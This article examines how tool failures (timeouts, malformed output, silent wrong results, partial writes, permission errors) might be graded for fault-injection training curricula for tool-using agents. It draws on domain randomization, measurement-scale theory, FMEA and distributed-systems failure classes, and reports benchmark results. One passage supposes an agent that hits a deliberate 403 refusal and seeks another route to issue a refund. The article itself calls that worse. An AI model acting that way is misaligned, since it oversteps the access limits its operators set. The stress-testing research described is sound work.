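# Can Tool Failures Be Ordered by Severity? Grading Faults for Training Curricula That Widen

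## What is a range-widening curriculum, and what does it demand of a fault?

A range-widening curriculum starts training a machine-learning system in one fixed, easy environment, then lets features of that environment vary over increasingly wide ranges as the system copes. Robotics researchers developed the method for physical quantities such as friction and weight. People who train language models to operate software have since borrowed it, because a model that has practised only on working software tends to handle failures badly. Friction varies by amount, but many software failures differ in kind, so the method may not carry over.

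### A refund agent and five ways to trip it

A tool-using agent is a language model that can call programs, known as tools, as well as write text. To call a tool, the model names it and fills in its arguments, then reads the reply before deciding what to do next. For example, an online shop's refund agent might have three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and email the customer. A customer writes that her kettle, order 1182, arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, finds a price of $60, refunds that amount and emails her to say so. An episode is the whole run, from her message to the agent's email.

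Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by letting it attempt many episodes, scoring each one, and adjusting the model to make what it did in the high-scoring episodes more likely. In a common method, described in *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the agent attempts the same task several times, and training pushes it towards the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, none beats the average and the agent learns nothing from the task, so the difficulty of the practice matters a great deal. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a system for training language models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty, adjusts the difficulty because training can stall completely on problems that are too easy or too hard.

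A tool fault is any departure of a tool's behaviour from what the agent's instructions lead it to expect, whether or not anything tells the agent so. Five fault types will do for most purposes, and the refund agent can run into each of them:

- Timeout. The agent calls the refund tool and, thirty seconds later, gets a message that the call timed out. The $60 may or may not have gone out.
- Malformed output. The look-up tool sends back a record that breaks off in the middle of the price, so that no program can parse it.
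- Silent wrong result. The look-up tool sends back a complete, tidy record with a price of $80. Nothing in it looks off.
- Partial write. The refund tool marks order 1182 as refunded in the shop's database and then fails before it instructs the bank.
- Permission error. The refund tool answers with HTTP code 403, "forbidden", because the agent's credentials no longer cover refunds.

The timeout, the broken record and the 403 are explicit faults because they show that something went wrong. The $80 price is a silent fault because it comes with no sign of an error. A partial write can be either, depending on what the refund tool reports afterwards.

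Waiting for real tools to break in these ways would take a long time, so researchers break them on purpose, which is called fault injection. A typical test, as *SSCBench* (2026) describes it, picks a task and an agent, introduces a controlled error at one tool call, records what follows and scores the outcome. The injector can be very simple. *AgentCheck* (2026) is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and changes the tools' replies. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) intercepts the agent's first tool call and returns a timeout message, a 401 or 403 code, or broken JSON (the text format in which most tools reply), then checks whether the agent recovers on its next turn. An injector that changes only replies cannot produce a partial write, because that fault is in the shop's records, so the tool itself has to stop halfway.

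It also matters whether the tool actually runs when a fault is injected. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses nine fault types. For six of them (timeout, rate limit, server error, authentication error, malformed reply, changed interface), the tool never runs and the agent gets an error message. For the other three (partial, stale or factually wrong data), the tool runs and only its reply is changed. Under this design, a timeout in the refund example never moves the money, so an agent that calls again cannot pay the customer twice, as it could with a real payment service.

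These injectors mostly set the fault rate as a number and draw the fault type from a list. The one in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) first determines whether to inject a fault, with a default probability of 20% per call, and then draws the type from a table. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) built its list from observed errors. It replayed agents on nine public benchmarks, logged 177,700 tool replies and found 24,510 errors (about 14%). It sorted these into eight families by what the error looked like, without ranking the families. During training it injects the families in balanced proportions, so that the agent meets the rare ones often enough to learn from them.

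The same fault rate can describe very different environments. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) varies its fault rate from 0 to 0.5 per tool step and points out that longer tasks therefore have more faults. For the refund agent's three calls, a rate of 0.2 means a 49% chance of at least one fault per episode. The 20% injector just described allows up to three recovery attempts, with success chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Only about one injected fault in ten outlasts all three, so a nominal 20% leaves roughly 2% of calls with a lasting failure.

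### From hand-set ranges to automatic ones

Robots learn slowly and wear out, so engineers prefer to train them in simulators, but no simulator matches the real machine exactly. The standard remedy is domain randomization, which draws each episode's friction, masses, surface textures and sensor noise at random from ranges broad enough that they probably include the real values. Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to tools. Typing errors in a user's request take the place of sensor noise, and temporary errors from a service take the place of a motor that responds differently from its model.

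Someone has to choose the ranges, though. An OpenAI team training a five-fingered robot hand in simulation chose them by hand, repeatedly adjusting the simulator and trying the robot. Those choices did not work as well after the robot's hardware changed. A controller from the team's 2018 project had averaged 18.8 successes in a row at turning a block to target positions. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same controller averaged 4.0 when the team put it back on the altered robot.

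Their answer was automatic domain randomization (ADR), which leaves the ranges to the training run. In the block task, an episode ends when the hand drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50 targets in a row, so performance is a count between 0 and 50. Each environment parameter $\lambda_i$ (friction, block size and so on) has its own range, from a lower end $\phi_i^L$ to an upper end $\phi_i^H$. The procedure, with the published settings, runs like this:

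1. Start every range at zero width, on the value that best matches the real robot.
2. Half the time, draw every parameter from its current range, run an episode, and use it as ordinary training data.
3. The other half of the time, do boundary sampling. Pick one parameter at random, toss a coin for the lower or the upper end of its range, fix the parameter exactly there, draw all the other parameters from their ranges as usual, and run an episode.
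4. Put the number of successes from that boundary episode into a buffer reserved for that end of that parameter.
5. When the buffer holds 240 results, average them and empty it. If the average is 20 successes or more, move that end outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or fewer, move it inward by 0.02. Anywhere between, leave it where it is.

No range may extend past 4.0. The boundary episodes also go into the training data, so the tests add little overhead. Each end of each parameter's range moves separately, based on its own evidence, so the range for friction can be wide while the range for block size has hardly grown.

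To measure how far the ranges have opened altogether, the paper uses an entropy, the average logarithm of the widths over all $d$ parameters:

$$\mathcal{H}(P_\phi) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

If every range has width 1, this comes to 0. Doubling every width adds 0.69, and halving every width subtracts 0.69. The hand-set ranges scored at most −0.348 and the widest automatic ones scored 0.393, which correspond to geometric mean widths of about 0.71 and 1.48.

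Over ten trials each on the real robot, the controller trained on hand-set ranges averaged 2.7 consecutive successes, and the one with the widest automatic ranges averaged 32.0. However, the second controller trained for longer and on more hardware. With equal settings and equal training time (just under 14 days), the controller trained on automatic ranges (ADR) averaged 13.3.

The team also checked whether the gradual widening mattered or only the final width. They froze the ranges ADR had reached at four sizes and trained new controllers from scratch on each. In simulation, the ADR run performed well much sooner than any of the frozen ones, and wider frozen ranges took longer to train on. This result makes the method attractive for tool faults, where it is tempting to switch on all the failures at once.

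### What happened to the algorithm

ADR is seven years old, and its exact procedure is now used mostly for comparison. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) runs it as a baseline, with the original 0.5 boundary sampling probability and a step of one tenth of each parameter's full interval. Other robotics work uses the name or the general idea with a different mechanism. In *ADEPT* (2026), "ADR" is a schedule that raises gravity from zero to its real value in 50 increments, one each time the running success rate passes 0.4. *LUCID* (2026) sets all its adaptive ranges from the average level of many simulated robots, each of which moves up a level after a success and down after a failure. Both adjust every parameter together, based on one measure of success.

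The closest method for language models is the puzzle system of Zeng and colleagues. It keeps a range of difficulty levels for each kind of puzzle and raises the top of the range by one level when accuracy there reaches 90%. This is boundary sampling with one parameter per kind of puzzle, and the puzzles involve no tools.

Work on tool agents has gone less far. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) controls difficulty with a single number, which rises by 3 when the average reward passes 0.5 and falls by 3 when it drops below zero. The number sets, among other things, how many tools the agent must choose among and how vague the user is, but it does not control tool faults. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen and colleagues) does inject faults. It starts with working tools and compares the agent's pass rates on clean and disturbed attempts at the same tasks. When the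 gap falls below 5 points, it raises both the frequency of the disturbance and the share of disturbed attempts, with the share capped at half. *Bench2Robust* (Chen and colleagues) moves through five phases of harder scenarios, each behind a threshold. Zhou and colleagues cite the 2019 paper as an example of a range that expands as competence grows, but they train on a fixed, even mix of 16 perturbation types and keep runtime tool errors out of training.

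Tool-agent work from 2025 and 2026 seems to have adopted the idea but not the algorithm. None of these four studies fixes one fault parameter at the edge of its range while drawing the others at random, and a search found no other tool-agent study that does, though it may have missed one. The number of episodes required does not look like the obstacle. Widening a fault rate from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.02 takes 20 moves, and at 240 tests per move that is 4,800 episodes if the agent passes every time. Chen and colleagues' noise training uses 2,048 episodes per batch (32 tasks with 64 attempts each). A likelier reason is that most of what these studies vary is not a quantity.

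### Four things the algorithm takes for granted

ADR operates on a number, whatever that number represents, but it gives sensible results only if the number meets four conditions. These conditions are inferred from the algorithm's steps, not quoted from the paper. The paper's own parameters were mostly properties such as friction and cube size, for which the conditions are easy to take for granted.

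The values must have an order. Boundary sampling fixes a parameter at the end of its range, and a range has ends only if its values line up from less to more. Strictly, a bare ranking would not be enough, because the algorithm also draws evenly from inside the range and moves its ends by a constant 0.02, and both of these need distances between values to mean something. (For a whole-number quantity such as action delay in time steps, the 2019 paper lets the parameter set how many values are in the draw.)

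A small step must change the environment only a little. When the average at the edge passes 20, the range extends to values on which the agent has not yet been tested, and the agent starts practising on them immediately. That is safe if performance at the new edge is close to performance at the old one, and Akkaya and colleagues designed their parameters to keep it close. For example, they multiply the default sliding friction by $e^{\lambda}$, so one step of 0.02 changes it by about 2%, even though the cap of 4.0 allows a 55-fold increase. If one step changed the environment a lot, the average could drop from above 20 to below 10. The range would then shrink, the agent would pass the test again at the old edge, and the range would keep growing and shrinking over the same values. In a tool setting, a step in Tang and colleagues' difficulty number can change the environment abruptly. The simulated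 user is an expert at every difficulty from 1 to 49, a beginner from 50 to 99, and a novice at 100, so most steps of 3 leave the user unchanged, but a step into the next band changes the type of user.

Performance must be monotone, meaning that it never improves as the parameter moves outward, because ADR tests only the two ends of the range and treats a pass there as a pass for everything between. Friction meets this condition even though too much and too little are both bad, because the range starts in the middle and each end has its own buffer. Zeng and colleagues chose difficulty levels so that anyone who can solve the harder problem can solve the easier one. For example, a model that can sort eleven numbers can sort ten. Tool faults are not guaranteed to have this property. Suppose the parameter is how far the look-up tool's price is from the true price. At $61 the refund agent has no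 reason to suspect an error, but at $6,000,000 for a kettle it probably does. The agent could then score better at an edge with absurd prices than in the middle, and the range would keep widening past plausible errors that the agent gets wrong. The agent would still practise on those errors, since training draws from the whole range, but the buffers would not show that it was failing on them.

The fault-free case must also sit at the easy end of the range. The range widens only after the agent passes, so training must start somewhere the agent already does well or can learn to. For the robot hand, that was the calibrated simulator, and the range could widen on both sides. For a tool, it is the tool working as described, and the range can usually widen on only one side, since a fault rate cannot go below zero. This condition can fail simply because the agent is bad at the task. In Chen and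 colleagues' *Bench2Robust* experiments, a small model (4 billion parameters) passed 21.1% of telephone-support tasks with working tools and 19.3% with faults. If widening had required passing half of all episodes, that model would have stayed at zero faults until it learned the task itself.

A per-call fault rate seems to meet all four demands. It runs in order from 0 to 1, zero is the fault-free case, and a step of 0.02 means that one more call in fifty goes wrong. Chen and colleagues' results roughly support the rest, though on a single random seed. On 402 customer-service tasks, the same small model's pass rate fell from 53.2% to 49.0%, 35.3% and 21.6% as the fault rate rose from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40%. By interpolation, each step of 0.02 lowers the pass rate by 1.4 to 2.7 points. However, those figures hold for that benchmark's particular mix of nine fault types, and the problem lies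 in the mix.

A parameter whose values are "timeout, malformed output, permission error" meets none of the four requirements. A curriculum cannot move 0.02 of the way from a timeout to a permission error, and the list has no edge at which to test. It has no fault-free end, because every entry is a fault. It also has no meaningful order until someone specifies what property to rank the faults by.

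## What can it mean to say that one tool failure is worse than another?

Someone who calls one tool failure worse than another may have any of five properties in mind:

- Harm. What the fault costs if nobody corrects it. A wrong price of $80 costs the shop $20, while a failed look-up costs the customer a delay.
- Difficulty. How far the fault lowers the pass rate of a given agent. This depends on the agent as much as on the fault, so one model may find a fault easy and another may find it hard.
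- Detectability. Whether the agent can tell from the reply that something went wrong, and what.
- Recoverability. Whether calling the tool again helps, and whether anyone can undo the effect. A second look-up costs nothing, but the refund agent has no tool for taking money back from a customer.
- Inclusion. Whether one class of misbehaviour contains another. A tool that may reply late or never can do everything that a tool that may only fall silent can do, and more besides.

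These properties often rank failures differently. The 403 reply does little harm and is impossible to miss, but the agent cannot restore its own credentials. The episode may still be easy to pass if the agent only has to tell the customer that a colleague will send her refund. The wrong $80 price is very hard to notice, but an agent that suspects an error can correct it by asking the customer for her receipt.

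Harm, as defined here, excludes any damage the agent does while trying to fix the failure. If the refund call times out and the agent does nothing more, the worst outcome is an unpaid customer. If it calls again without checking, the shop may pay twice. That second payment counts against the timeout's recoverability.

Only difficulty requires experiments with real agents. Someone who knows the tools can make a reasonable judgement of the other four in advance. Whether those judgements can go into a curriculum as numbers depends on what the numbers mean.

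### What the numbers on a scale can bear

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members were still divided when they reported in 1940. The psychologist S. S. Stevens thought they were arguing about the meaning of "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by which changes to the numerals preserve the information the scale records. Lengths can be converted from inches to centimetres without losing this information, for example, but squaring every value would lose some of it.

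| Scale | What the numbers express | Changes that lose nothing | Statistics that become meaningful | Example among tool faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Counts, most common value | Fault type |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Harm graded mild, serious or grave |
| Interval | Equal differences | $x' = ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Mean, standard deviation | The clock time at which a fault strikes |
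| Ratio | Equal ratios, with a true zero | $x' = ax$, with $a > 0$ | Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) | Delay in seconds |

Each scale also permits the statistics in the rows above it. On an ordinal scale, relabelling the grades can change which group has the higher mean, even when the order of the grades stays the same. If three look-up faults are graded 2, 2 and 2 for harm, and three refund faults 1, 1 and 3, the look-up faults have the higher mean, 2 against about 1.7. If the top grade is then labelled 10 instead of 3, the refund faults average 4 and look worse, although the faults themselves have not changed. The medians, 2 and 1, are the same under both sets of labels.

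Automatic domain randomization samples uniformly from a range and widens it in constant steps, so it needs at least what Stevens called an interval scale. Friction and a per-call fault rate qualify, because each has a true zero and meaningful ratios. Harm grades have neither, so a curriculum that widened a range of grades from 1 towards 10 would depend on how someone had arbitrarily numbered them.

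Some statisticians do not accept Stevens's typology. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use it to decide which analyses to allow have never addressed the original objections to it and ignore decades of later work on data analysis. Stevens conceded that psychologists often took means of ordinal data and got useful results. He thought a ban would do no good, but pointed out that the means are wrong to the extent that the gaps between grades are unequal.

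The idea behind the typology is narrower and easier to defend than a ban on certain calculations. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates it as the principle that if two sets of numbers are equally legitimate descriptions of the same thing, we should use only statistics that do not depend on which set we chose. We can apply it by relabeling the grades, repeating the calculation and checking whether the conclusion changes.

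### Multiplying grades

Engineers have graded failures for decades, but their best-known method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fails the relabelling test. In FMEA, a team lists the ways a product or process can go wrong and scores each from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection. Severity is how bad the effect is, occurrence is how often the cause arises, and detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss the problem, so a detection score of 10 means they almost certainly will. The team traditionally multiplies the three scores into a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000 and starts with the failure that has the highest number.

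In one made-up failure, the refund agent refunds the same order twice, and the team scores this 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 3 for detection. In another, it misspells the customer's name in the email, which the team scores 3, 8 and 5. The products of the scores are 108 and 120, so the team should deal with the spelling first.

That result depends on the labels. The severity scores express only an order, since nobody has shown that the gap between 8 and 9 is the same size as the gap between 3 and 4. If the team had labelled its top two grades 12 and 15 instead of 9 and 10, the double refund would have scored 144 and come first. Multiplication would be safe if all three scores were on ratio scales, because changing a unit would multiply every product by the same factor and keep the order the same. Many combinations also tie, since 1,000 combinations of scores give only 120 distinct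 products. For example, a failure scored 10, 2, 5 gets the same 100 as one scored 2, 5, 10.

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the product of the scores with a table. The table assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority for action, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The double refund gets high priority and the misspelt name a lower one. The table still depends on judgement, because a committee had to decide the priority of each combination, but anyone can read those decisions and dispute them. Renaming a 9 as a 12 would not change any failure's priority.

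Two of FMEA's three scores are relevant to a training curriculum, and they correspond roughly to harm and detectability. The third, occurrence, helps a manufacturer decide what to fix, because it measures how often a part fails. In fault injection, the designer sets that frequency, so occurrence is a setting of the environment and doesn't measure how bad a particular fault is.

### A ranking that needs no grades

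Specialists in distributed systems, in which separate computers cooperate by exchanging messages, do rank failures, without scoring them. De Florio's doctoral thesis, *A Fault-Tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2000), follows the standard definitions, in which a failure is a departure of the delivered service from its specification, an error is the wrong internal state behind the failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. One system's failure can therefore be a fault for whatever relies on it, as when the look-up tool's failure is a fault for the agent.

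De Florio takes his classes of failure from Cristian's *Understanding fault-tolerant distributed systems* (1991). In a crash failure, the tool stops replying until someone restarts it. An omission failure is a single missing reply. A timing failure is a reply that comes outside the agreed time, usually too late. An arbitrary failure can be anything, including a wrong price or different prices for two callers. It is also called a Byzantine failure, after a 1982 puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan of attack although some of them are traitors.

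Each of these classes lies inside the next:

$$\text{crash} \subset \text{omission} \subset \text{timing} \subset \text{arbitrary}$$

Mahe, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) explain the first two steps in *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric*. A crash is an omission in which every reply after a certain moment is missing, and an omission is a reply that is infinitely late. The last step follows because the arbitrary class contains every kind of fault.

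The first step has an exception that matters for the refund tool. De Florio notes that crashes count as omissions in systems that keep no memory between requests. A look-up tool is roughly like that, but a refund tool has to keep a record of whom it has paid. If it crashes and restarts without that record, which Cristian's scheme calls an amnesia crash, it may refund order 1182 a second time, which no number of missing replies would cause.

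*Fault Tolerance*, a set of lecture notes, calls crash failures the least severe and arbitrary failures the most severe. This ranking is based on inclusion, meaning that each more severe class includes the less severe ones, and it doesn't measure harm. A refund tool that crashes for a whole day probably costs the shop more than one wrong price does, even though the wrong price is an arbitrary failure.

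Inclusion does provide a guarantee for protocols, the fixed rules by which computers exchange messages. Every omission is a timing failure, so a proof that a protocol works whatever timing failures occur also covers omissions, and no one has to test them separately. Cristian, Aghili and colleagues (1985), in *Atomic Broadcast*, used this principle to build a family of protocols that deliver the same messages to every computer in a group. The simplest tolerates only omissions, and the most sophisticated tolerates any kind of fault. They report that a protocol becomes more complex and needs more resources to run as it tolerates more types of fault.

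In their 1993 survey *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, Barborak, Malek and Dahbura give the classic result that a group of computers must have more than three times as many members as arbitrarily faulty ones if the working members are always to agree. Tolerating one such fault therefore takes at least four computers. This limit disappears if messages carry signatures that a faulty computer cannot forge. Hiltunen, Immanuel and Schlichting (1999), in *Supporting Customized Failure Models for Distributed Software*, add that assuming processors only crash requires much less overhead, but leaves a system with no protection against other kinds of fault.

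Designers can also move a tool into a smaller class by adding redundancy. De Florio describes a standard trick in which two processors run the same instructions, compare results after each one, and shut down when they disagree, so that wrong values become crashes. The shop could do something similar by having its look-up tool read the price from two copies of the database and return an error if they differ. The $80 price would then be an explicit fault instead of a silent one, but every order would need a second query.

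### Where the ranking stops

The chain above leaves out response failures, a class in Cristian's scheme that matters a great deal for tools. In a response failure, the tool gives a wrong answer or makes a wrong change to its own records. A wrong price returned immediately is a response failure but not a timing failure, and the reverse is true of a correct price returned a minute late. Neither class contains the other, so they cannot be ranked by inclusion. With response failures added, the classes form a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs can be compared and others cannot.

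Some published rankings put value failures and timing failures in a single order, but only by redefining a class. Barborak and colleagues can rank "incorrect computation" above timing failures because their class covers mistimed results as well as wrong values. Their ranking is correct under their definitions, but it does not mean that a wrong price is worse than a late one.

De Florio also suggests comparing classes by counting the behaviours each one allows and calling the class with more behaviours weaker. Counting would order any two classes with finite counts, including wrong answers and late ones. But the result would depend on how finely the behaviours were divided. Dividing late replies into "one minute late", "two minutes late" and so on could make timing failures weaker than response failures. His formula also adds the counts of two classes to get the count of their union, which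 counts shared behaviours twice when the classes overlap, as omissions and crashes do. Inclusion has neither problem, because it depends only on whether everything in one class is also in the other.

Even among specialists, which failure counts as worst depends on the setting. In one branch of theory, programs cooperate by reading and writing shared objects instead of sending messages. *Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* calls the models in which a faulty object may never respond especially malicious, and says they make the programmer's task essentially impossible. The other models guarantee a response, though in one of them it can be arbitrary. No response is worse than an arbitrary one for a program that must wait for an answer before it can do anything else.

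Inclusion also guarantees much less for a trained agent than for a designed protocol. A proof covers every behaviour in a class, but a pass rate is an average over the behaviours that came up. Suppose the refund agent trains on a class in which 90% of faults are wrong prices and 10% are missing replies. It learns to check each price against the customer's receipt and passes 80% of the wrong-price episodes, but it never learns what to do when no reply comes and fails all of those episodes. Its pass rate is 72% on the whole class and zero on the smaller class of missing replies. The theory doesn't rule this out, and no published study seems to have tested how often it happens with tool agents.

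Cristian's classes therefore provide very little ordering of the five fault types. A timeout is an omission or a timing failure. Malformed output and a silent wrong result are both response failures, and the theory does not rank them. A partial write is the kind of response failure that leaves the tool's own records wrong.

### A refusal may be correct service

Permission errors don't fit well into any of these classes. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, define correct service as service that implements the system's function, meaning what the system is intended to do. A refund tool is intended to refuse callers who lack permission. If the agent's credentials don't cover refunds, the tool is working correctly when it returns the 403, and would fail if it issued the refund.

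Avizienis and his co-authors describe a second kind of failure, in which a system follows its specification but the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. A lapsed credential can be an example. Suppose the shop meant the agent to keep its refund rights, but nobody had thought about renewal and the credentials expired over a weekend. The tool followed rules that did not do what the shop wanted.

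The agent gets the same 403 whether its credentials lapsed by accident or it was deliberately refused. Either one is a tool fault if the agent's instructions said it could issue refunds, because the reply differs from what the agent was told to expect. But the agent should stop after a deliberate refusal, and looking for another way to send the money makes things worse. A severity scale that treats every 403 as an obstacle to overcome would miss this difference. In the scores below, the 403 comes from credentials that lapsed by accident.

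### Scoring the five types

Inclusion helps little and difficulty has not been measured, so the table grades each fault type on the three remaining criteria, harm, detectability and recoverability, from 1 (mildest) to 3 (worst). The examples come from the refund agent. For harm, 1 is a delay, 2 is money that is or may be wrong, and 3 is money that is wrong while the records show no problem. For detectability, 1 is a reply that makes the problem clear, 2 is a reply that shows something went wrong but not the resulting state, and 3 is a reply that looks normal. For recoverability, 1 means the agent can simply call again, 2 means it must check something first, and 3 means it needs a person. In these examples, the partial write ends with a vague error message, and the look-up tool shows whether an order has been refunded.

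| Fault | Harm | Detectability | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed record from the look-up tool | 1: refund delayed | 1: visibly broken | 1: look up again |
| Permission error from the refund tool | 1: refund delayed | 1: the code gives the reason | 3: someone must restore access |
| Timeout from the refund tool | 2: customer may be unpaid | 2: unclear whether the $60 went out | 2: check the order, then retry |
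| Silent wrong price from the look-up tool | 2: shop loses $20 | 3: looks normal | 2: check the receipt before paying |
| Partial write by the refund tool | 3: unpaid, but marked as refunded | 2: unclear what was done | 3: someone must correct the database |

The timeout's middle grade for detectability reflects an unavoidable limit. Sabel and Marzullo (1994) point out in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* that crashes cannot be reliably detected in an asynchronous system, where messages may take any length of time. A caller who has waited thirty seconds cannot tell whether a refund tool has crashed or is just slow. The agent needs to know which, but the timeout message shows only that no answer came.

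One fault is worse than another on this table if it has a higher grade on at least one criterion and a lower grade on none. There are ten pairs of types, and seven of them have an order:

- The malformed record is milder than each of the other four.
- The permission error is milder than the partial write.
- The refund timeout is milder than the silent wrong price and milder than the partial write.

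The remaining three pairs have no order. The permission error is easier to notice, less harmful and harder to recover from than either the timeout or the wrong price. The wrong price is harder to notice than the partial write, but does less harm and is easier to recover from. Five of the 120 possible rankings of the five types agree with every comparison the table supports, and nothing in the table favours one of them over the rest.

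Adding up each row would produce a full ranking, from 3 for the malformed record through 5, 6 and 7 to 8 for the partial write, but the grades are ordinal, so the totals, like the FMEA products, depend on how the grades are numbered. The permission error totals 5 and the timeout 6, but if the worst grade for recoverability were written as 5 instead of 3, the permission error would total 7 and overtake the timeout. The seven ordered pairs rest on the judgements alone, so no renumbering that keeps the grades in order can reverse them. In the other three pairs, each fault is worse on some criterion, and widening the gaps between that criterion's grades far enough will always give that fault the higher total. The ranking of those pairs therefore depends on the arithmetic.

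These judgements are open to dispute. A shop that sells $5 mugs might reasonably decide that a wrong price does no more harm than a delay. Small changes to the example can change the order too. If the partial write ended with a success message instead of an error, its detectability grade would rise to 3. It would then also be worse than the silent wrong price, leaving only two pairs unordered.

A bigger problem is that each row is a fault type at a particular tool, and changing the tool can change all three grades. If the look-up tool times out, the customer waits a little longer, no money is in doubt, and the agent can call again at once, so the fault scores 1, 1 and 1. A timeout on the refund tool scores 2, 2 and 2. Faults of different types can also have identical grades, as the look-up timeout and the malformed record do. The refund timeout and the silent wrong price are different types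 too, but their grades differ only in how hard the fault is to notice.

How bad a failure is depends on what the call does. A look-up only reads data, so repeating it changes nothing, but repeating a refund could pay the customer twice. Sending an email falls between the two. After a timeout, it is unclear whether the customer got the message, but if the agent sends another, at worst she reads the same news twice.

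## Which tool failures do agents handle worst in experiments?

Nobody can tell how hard a fault is until agents have run into it. Three benchmarks from 2026 inject several types of fault and publish results for each, but the results differ on which type is worst. In *Bench2Robust*, a small model did worst after plain server errors and best after wrong values that came with no warning. Across the 21 models in AgentRobustBench, rejected credentials hurt performance most. In ToolMaze, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran on nine larger models in *When Tools Fail*, silent faults were the hardest. Much of this difference comes from how the benchmarks work, and some comes from the agents.

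### Nine faults and one small model

Chen and colleagues base most of *Bench2Robust* on customer-service tasks for an online shop, such as changing an address, exchanging an item or cancelling an order. A much larger language model plays the customer. Each time the agent calls a tool, the injector leaves the call unchanged with probability 60% and otherwise draws one of nine faults. It injects at most five faults per episode and never more than two in a row on the same tool. Without these limits, an agent that made ten calls would meet four faults on average. Chen and colleagues describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail.

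Chen and colleagues tested seven models but give results by fault type for only one, which has 4 billion parameters. On 402 tasks not seen in training, it passed 64.3% with working tools and 20.1% with faults. Its pass rate with faults rose to 36.9% with hints, and to 40.8% with hints plus reinforcement learning on faulty tools.

The hints are text in the agent's instructions. They list substitutes for some tools and give estimates, for each tool and error, of how often the agent still succeeds. They also include six rules, one of which is to retry a failed tool at least once before trying anything else. The system updates the estimates after each test episode according to whether the agent succeeded, so the results with hints include some feedback from the test itself.

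Pass rates by fault type, in per cent, with the faults that were hardest for the base model first:

| Fault type | What the agent receives | Chance per call | Base model | With hints | Hints and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | HTTP code 500, 502 or 503 | 5% | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Malformed reply | Text that no program can parse | 4% | 11.5 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Timeout | A message that the request timed out after 30 seconds | 6% | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
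| Authentication error | HTTP code 401 or 403 | 3% | 13.5 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
| Schema drift (a changed interface) | A message that a field is unknown or missing | 3% | 14.9 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Rate limit | HTTP code 429, "too many requests" | 5% | 15.2 | 33.1 | 40.5 |
| Partial data | A normal reply with important fields empty | 5% | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Stale data | A normal reply with an old status, such as "pending" for a delivered order | 4% | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
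| Factual error | A normal reply with values 10–25% too high or too low | 5% | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

The first six faults block the call, while the last three are silent and change only the reply. A factual error, for example, would change the $60 kettle's price to between $45 and $54 or between $66 and $75.

Repeating a call is therefore safe after an explicit fault but can do harm after a silent one. If the refund tool pays $60 and the injector changes the amount in the reply to $70, an agent that calls again to correct the amount pays the customer twice. Chen and colleagues say they do not simulate partial writes, where a call fails after doing part of its work, so their table has no row for them. The other two benchmarks don't inject partial writes either.

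### Giving up at the first error

For the base model, every explicit fault was harder than every silent one. That looks odd, because the agent can see that an explicit fault has occurred and can usually clear it by calling again. A second call has a 60% chance of a clean reply, and after two faults in a row the third call is always clean, unless the benchmark blocks that tool for the whole episode.

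The base model often didn't make the second call. In one episode, a customer wanted to exchange a coffee machine and a laptop. The model's first look-up returned a malformed reply, and it immediately transferred her to a human, although another tool could have found her account by email. In another episode, the model finished two of a customer's three requests, got an error because a required field was missing, and transferred her to a human without cancelling her last order. Chen and colleagues chose these episodes as illustrations, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. But the averages also suggest that the base model tended to give up early. It took 11.9 steps per episode with working tools and only 10.3 with faults, even though recovering from a fault takes extra steps. With hints it took 12.8.

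The hints helped most with faults where a retry is the obvious response. They raised the pass rate by 18 to 25 points for timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed replies, and by about 12 points for authentication errors and schema drift. They helped less with faults the agent might not notice, since advice to retry is then of little use. The gain was 8.5 points for partial data and 2.7 for stale data, and the pass rate fell by 4.6 points for factual errors.

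The base model's low scores on explicit faults seem to mostly reflect a missing habit. A 503 code is not hard to understand, and the model's pass rate after a 503 error rose fivefold without any change to the model.

### When the scorer wants a retry

Zhou and colleagues used a much simpler setting to test whether agents call a tool again after it fails. They first released their benchmark, AgentRobustBench, as RobustBench-TC in the workshop paper *When Simulation Lies*. It has 199 short tasks, each with a single correct tool call or set of calls. In the tool-fault part, the model's first call always fails with one of six fixed error messages. On its next turn, the model earns full credit for the correct call and nothing if it gives up or makes a wrong call.

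The benchmark covers the same six explicit types as *Bench2Robust* and no silent ones. Zhou and colleagues list silent faults, including tools that report success without changing anything, as candidates for later versions. The 21 models are OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 that anyone can run locally, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

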